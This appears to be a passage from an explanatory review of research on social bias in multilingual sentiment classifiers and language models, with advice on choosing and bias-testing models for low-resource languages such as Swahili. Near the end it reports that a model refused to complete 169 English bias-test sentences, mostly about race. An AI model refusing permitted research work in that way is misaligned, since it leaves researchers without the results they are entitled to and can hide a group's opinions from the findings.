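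This is nearly the reverse of the EMNLP study's conclusion about causes. Both studies found that labels from other languages can add bias, as they did for Chinese gender bias and Spanish anti-immigrant bias in the EMNLP study. Their findings differ on whether multilingual pre-training usually does. Levy and colleagues have the better design for answering that question, because their models differ less in other ways, though they used only about 6,600 labelled examples per language. Their result for fine-tuning is less secure, because the labelled data mixed Amazon reviews with Italian tweets and hotel reviews and Hebrew Facebook comments. The shifts in predicted sentiment were smaller when they used only Amazon reviews, so some of the added bias may come from mixing kinds of text instead of mixing languages. Their study also can't test the prediction about gender agreement, because the 30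 comparisons measure only differences between racial, religious and national groups. In the 54 sentences that mention only gender, they found no significant difference between women and men, though a sample that small could easily miss one. In sentences that also name a race, religion or nationality, the predictions for women and men did differ significantly in many of the languages.

Later work on larger models found that multilingual pre-training *reduced* bias. In *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024) trained five monolingual models with 2.6 billion parameters each, in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, and one slightly larger multilingual model. Each model was trained on about 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), split equally among the five languages for the multilingual model. The multilingual model was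 less biased than the monolingual ones on two tests of stereotypes, one of which uses questions about people that the accompanying text doesn't answer. *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance* (2023) compared existing models similar to BERT and also reports lower average bias in the multilingual ones.

Both of these studies measured bias in pre-trained models without fine-tuning them to rate sentiment, and that bias may not match the bias of a sentiment classifier built from the same model. Goldfarb-Tarrant's thesis found that the most common measure of bias in pre-trained models does not predict how fair the systems built from them will be. The results of Nie and colleagues are therefore good evidence that training on text in several languages doesn't always make a model more biased, but they can't show whether a sentiment classifier built from their multilingual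 model would be fairer than one built from a monolingual model.

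## Choosing and checking a model for a language with little labelled data

Studies disagree about whether multilingual pre-training adds bias, so an engineer can't pick the fairer model from published results alone. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend that engineers look beyond aggregate scores, watch for bias that comes from other languages, pay particular attention to racial bias, consider compressed models, and avoid assuming that more data will reduce bias. Only the advice on compression favours a particular kind of model, and the rest is mostly about testing.

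### Whether to collect labels in the target language

The recommendations do not include collecting labels in the target language. In the study, training the multilingual model on target-language labels instead of English ones made it less biased in some tests and more biased in others. The study also compared only 200,000 target-language reviews with none, while a team with a small budget might collect 2,000.

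Accuracy is a better reason to collect labels. *M-ABSA* (2025) introduces a dataset for a more detailed kind of sentiment analysis, in which a model finds what a review comments on, assigns it to a category and classifies the writer's opinion of it. When mT5, a multilingual model from Google, was trained for this task on English labels alone, its best scores outside English were in German (33.99%) and Dutch (31.85%), two close relatives of English. Transfer was weaker for languages with fewer resources, especially those outside the Indo-European family, so English labels tend to help least in the languages that have the fewest labels of their own.

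*Zero-Shot to Full-Resource* (2026), a study of similar tasks, includes a cheaper substitute called code-switching. A large language model replaces important words in English training sentences, including those that carry the sentiment, with words from the target language. Each sentence keeps the rating of the English original. If "foreigner" were replaced with the Japanese *gaijin*, the classifier would learn the English word's tone for *gaijin*, the mismatch that worried Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. The study measured accuracy but not bias, so a team using this method should test for bias itself.

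A team that chooses a zero-shot model still needs some labelled data to measure the model's accuracy. If a model rates 60% of 500 labelled reviews correctly, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.043). That is precise enough to detect a loss as large as the 18 points Keung and colleagues measured in Japanese, but not a one-point difference between two good candidates.

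### Which base model to use

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that both pre-training text and labels can import prejudices from other cultures. In their study, no zero-shot model was clearly less biased than its monolingual counterpart, but Levy and colleagues found that multilingual pre-training reduced bias about as often as it increased it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues don't tell engineers to avoid multilingual models, and the evidence wouldn't support that rule.

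For many languages, developers have hardly any choice but to use a multilingual model. *Zero-Shot to Full-Resource* used only multilingual models in its experiments without target-language labels, on the assumption that good monolingual ones are generally unavailable for such languages. A monolingual model also needs enough text in its language to learn from. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use for pre-training, is 42.6% English and 0.01% Swahili according to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, although more than 100 million people speak Swahili.

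If a monolingual model exists, the team should fine-tune both it and a multilingual model on the same target-language labels and compare their bias. The team can also fine-tune a second copy of the multilingual model only on English reviews, which adds a zero-shot candidate and takes some extra computing time.

### Whether to use a distilled model

A distilled model is a small network trained to imitate a larger one, so it takes less computation to run. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with public distilled versions of BERT and multilingual BERT rather than shrinking their finished classifiers, so their results may not hold for other ways of compressing a classifier.

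Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez measured the loss of accuracy with F1, which combines precision and recall. For a given star rating, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that rating that are correct, and recall is the share of reviews with that rating that the model identifies correctly. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1, and a low value of either precision or recall pulls it down. For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 give an F1 of only 0.45.

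| Model | F1, full-size | F1, distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, monolingual | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Chinese, monolingual | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| German, monolingual | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| English, monolingual | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Zero-shot, on English reviews | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The distilled monolingual models lost an average of one F1 point (0.01), though the Chinese model lost three. There is no figure for Spanish because no distilled monolingual Spanish model existed at the time.

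Distillation generally reduced gender bias in the monolingual models. In the zero-shot models, it reduced racial bias but significantly increased gender bias in German, Spanish and Chinese. The paper describes these results as lower bias in most cases, with a few exceptions. For a team building a zero-shot model, the increases in gender bias matter more than that summary suggests, because they occurred in three of the four target languages other than English.

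The results therefore justify including a distilled model among the candidates, but not preferring one without testing it. They also don't show that size itself caused the changes, because the distilled zero-shot model trained on the English reviews for less than half as many steps as the full-size one (33,336 compared with 75,000). It scored one point lower on American reviews, and the gap could be larger in the target languages. In earlier research that the paper cites, compression made some image models more biased and some text-generating models less biased.

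### What to test before release

More data may not reduce bias, so a team should repeat its bias test after every change to the model or training data, even one that seems harmless, such as adding more English reviews.

Racial bias needs particular attention partly because most existing tests are about gender. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed 106 papers published by the end of 2024 and found that 87% studied sexism. The groups to test depend on the country. For example, researchers in India have added caste to their tests, and those in China have added household registration, an official status that can affect how people are treated.

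The survey also describes ways to handle differences in how languages mark gender. Finnish has a single pronoun, *hän*, for "he" and "she", so "He was timid" and "She was timid" have the same Finnish translation. Some researchers used names or words like "man" and "woman" instead. French adjectives, like Spanish ones, can change with gender, so translators used a verb rather than an adjective for "Women talk a lot", and only the word for "women" or "men" differed. A native speaker can translate a set of templates in a few hours, so a team can make its own test.

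Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise teams to choose a model by examining its errors at each sentiment score and considering what the application will do with them. Suppose a delivery company in Kenya has 4,000 Swahili reviews of its couriers, each with a star rating. The company wants software that sends any review with a predicted score of 1 or 2 to a manager, who may suspend the courier. The team uses 3,000 reviews for fine-tuning, 500 to choose when to stop training, and 500 to measure accuracy. On the last 500, model A, which is multilingual, rates 58% correctly and model B, which is monolingual, rates 61% correctly, a difference too small to decide between them.

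The team then writes 1,000 counterfactual pairs in which the courier belongs to the ethnic majority in one sentence and to a minority in the other. It names the group in both sentences to avoid comparing a rare noun with a common pronoun.

| Majority score, minority score | Pairs, model A | Pairs, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 900 | 970 |
| 5, 4 | 80 | 0 |
| 4, 5 | 20 | 0 |
| 5, 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 3, 5 | 0 | 10 |
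| **Aggregate bias score** | **0.06** | **0.06** |

Both models have the same aggregate score, well inside the 3% band. Model A changes its score in far more pairs than model B, but it never moves a review across the line between 2 and 3, so it would send the manager the same reviews whichever group the courier belonged to. In 20 pairs, model B would send only the review of the minority courier.

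The team should read those 20 pairs. If the sentences are positive, model B could get minority couriers suspended for good reviews, and if they are negative, it misses complaints about majority couriers. The fault may also come from a single template or word for the minority, in which case the team should write paraphrases and test again. It should also retrain both models from several random starting points to see whether the pattern persists.

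If it does, model A is the better choice for this application. If the company instead only showed customers each courier's average predicted score, the team would have less reason to prefer model A, because both models would lower minority couriers' averages by the same amount on these sentences.

### Languages with little text of any kind

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez simulated a shortage of labels by ignoring the labelled reviews available in each target language. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus* describes every language in the corpus as relatively high-resource and well studied. The study's multilingual model had therefore been pretrained on plenty of unlabelled Japanese and German. A language like Swahili has little labelled or unlabelled text for the model to learn from, and the study can't show how that affects bias.

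Few other studies can fill this gap. Gamboa and colleagues reviewed 106 papers containing 376 tests, counting each language separately. About 70% of the tests are in languages from the two best-resourced classes. Swahili has fewer than five tests, and Hausa and Javanese have none. Only eight papers measured bias through a model's performance on classification tasks, and about 70% of the 106 did not try to reduce the bias they found. The survey does not test whether bias transfers between languages.

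Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English: Evaluating Social Bias and Debiasing Methods in a Low-Resource Setting*, did include two languages with less data, Thai and Indonesian. Despite its title, this is not the companion paper by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. Zhou and Lu used Google Translate to translate American sentences about gender, race, nationality and religion into four languages. They then changed the words that carry the stereotype, such as the name of a group, and measured how much this changed the probability that a model assigned to the rest of the sentence. A score of zero means no change. Four of their six models show how varied the results were:

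| Model | English | Chinese | Indonesian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 46.76 | 57.91 | 58.92 | 90.69 |
| Gemma 3 | 17.48 | 26.51 | 15.16 | 31.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 11.43 | 26.40 | 24.59 | 12.96 |
| LLaMA 3 | 7.68 | 11.04 | 9.13 | 10.21 |

Multilingual BERT, the type of model that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used, scored almost twice as high in Thai as in English. A shortage of text does not explain the whole pattern, because Indonesian scored lower than Chinese in five of the six models even though Common Crawl contains about five times as much Chinese as Indonesian. The measure also counts changes in either direction, so a model that is unstable in Thai would get a high score without favouring any stereotype.

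Qwen 2.5 may show the opposite problem. Zhou and Lu attribute its low Thai score to poor comprehension because, they say, the model does not support Thai. Their explanation is less certain because Qwen's developers list Thai as a supported language. If they are right, the model's low accuracy in Thai hides its bias, which can also happen in a sentiment classifier.

Zhou and Lu also fine-tuned multilingual models on English text with methods that reduce bias, and they report that the benefits carried over to the other languages. One of these methods, counterfactual data augmentation, adds copies of sentences with the group words swapped. The experiment doesn't test whether bias itself transfers, but a team with no target-language labels could try these methods.

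### Large language models that work from a prompt

A team can now prompt a large language model to rate each review instead of fine-tuning a classifier. The team then doesn't have to choose between English and target-language labels, but the ratings won't necessarily be more accurate. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) compared the two approaches for detecting hate speech in 14 languages. Fine-tuning the small open models LLaMA 3 and Gemma worked better than prompting GPT-4o or two small models. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the ranking may have changed.

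Recent research on bias in these models mostly compares languages. For *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash complete 4,900 pairs of sentences, one in English and one in Swahili, such as "If a woman was successful, people would think...". The sentences covered nine categories, including race, religion and migration status. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each of the 19,600 completions contained a stereotype and whether its tone was positive, negative or neutral.

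The overall rate of stereotypes hardly differed between the languages, at 43.4% in English and 44.8% in Swahili for GPT-5.2, and 37.9% and 38.0% for Gemini. But GPT-5.2's rate for race and ethnicity was 39.2% in English and 51.2% in Swahili. Among Gemini's stereotypical completions, the neutral share was 19.8% in English and 40.1% in Swahili. The content of the stereotypes also differed. In Gemini's English completions, a successful woman was "bossy or difficult", while in Swahili people would think that she had perhaps been lucky or had help. The paper concludes that bias changes form between languages instead of transferring.

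The experiment can't establish the second half of that claim, because it includes no model that learned only from Swahili. Some of Gemini's Swahili stereotypes could still come from English text. The Swahili sentences were also machine translations, and native speakers found many errors in them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the true differences between the two languages are probably larger, because translations close to English would make them look more alike. That is plausible where the phrasing is only awkward, but a mistranslated group name could create a difference unrelated to bias.

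Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for the sources of bias inside three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3). They gave each model sentences with a gap, such as "(blank) are always too sensitive about things", and compared the probabilities of "Women" and "Men". They estimated how much each neuron, a small computing unit in the network, contributed to the difference. They selected the 500 neurons that contributed most for each of four languages (English, Chinese, German and Filipino) and counted how many each pair of languages shared.

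The overlap ranged from 6.6% for Chinese and Filipino in Olmo to 30.6% for English and Chinese in Llama. Gamboa and colleagues consider these figures low and conclude that the models store bias largely separately for each language. But each model has hundreds of thousands of such neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share fewer than one on average. Even 6.6% is 33 shared neurons, which suggests that bias in different languages relies partly on a shared mechanism. The low figures for Filipino are also hard to interpret, because the Filipino sentences covered only gender and sexuality, while those for the other languages covered up to seven kinds of bias.

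Switching off the neurons the method identified reduced Llama's score on a separate bias test from 0.47 to 0.07, and its accuracy on general knowledge questions from 53% to 43%. A model that answered the bias test at random would score zero, so some of the apparent improvement may come from lost ability. Like the Swahili study, this one compares languages within finished models and doesn't test transfer. Shared neurons could mean that a bias spread from one language to another, or that the model learned similar biases from each.

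The 2023 results therefore don't show whether a prompted model will be fairer than a fine-tuned one, but the same test works for both. The team can ask the model to score every counterfactual pair from 1 to 5, using the prompt planned for the real system. It should also add a row and a column for refusals to the contingency table. GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 of the English sentences, 104 of them about race or ethnicity, and none of the Swahili ones. If a model refuses to rate reviews that mention one group, that group's opinions disappear from the results without affecting the aggregate bias score. Testing only in English would also misrepresent how often the model refuses in the target language.

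### Availability of the data and models

A team can no longer download the paper's training reviews from their original sources. Amazon has stopped hosting Keung and colleagues' multilingual corpus, and Hugging Face, a website that distributes datasets and models, lists it as defunct. Amazon has also stopped distributing the larger collection of American reviews, according to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *KeyError*. The multilingual corpus was licensed only for academic research, so companies could not have used it to build a product. A company that wants to train a zero-shot model needs another source of English reviews.

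Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues released their code and models on GitHub, including versions saved during training. They report 1,525 models, but the numbers in their appendix give 1,425, and that total counts the zero-shot models five times, once per language. Anyone who can still download the finished models can repeat the bias tests without the missing training reviews, because the test sentences are separate. They could also calculate the bias for each random starting point, which the paper does not report. Repeating the fine-tuning with matched learning rates would require new reviews, so the results would not be directly comparable with those from 2023.
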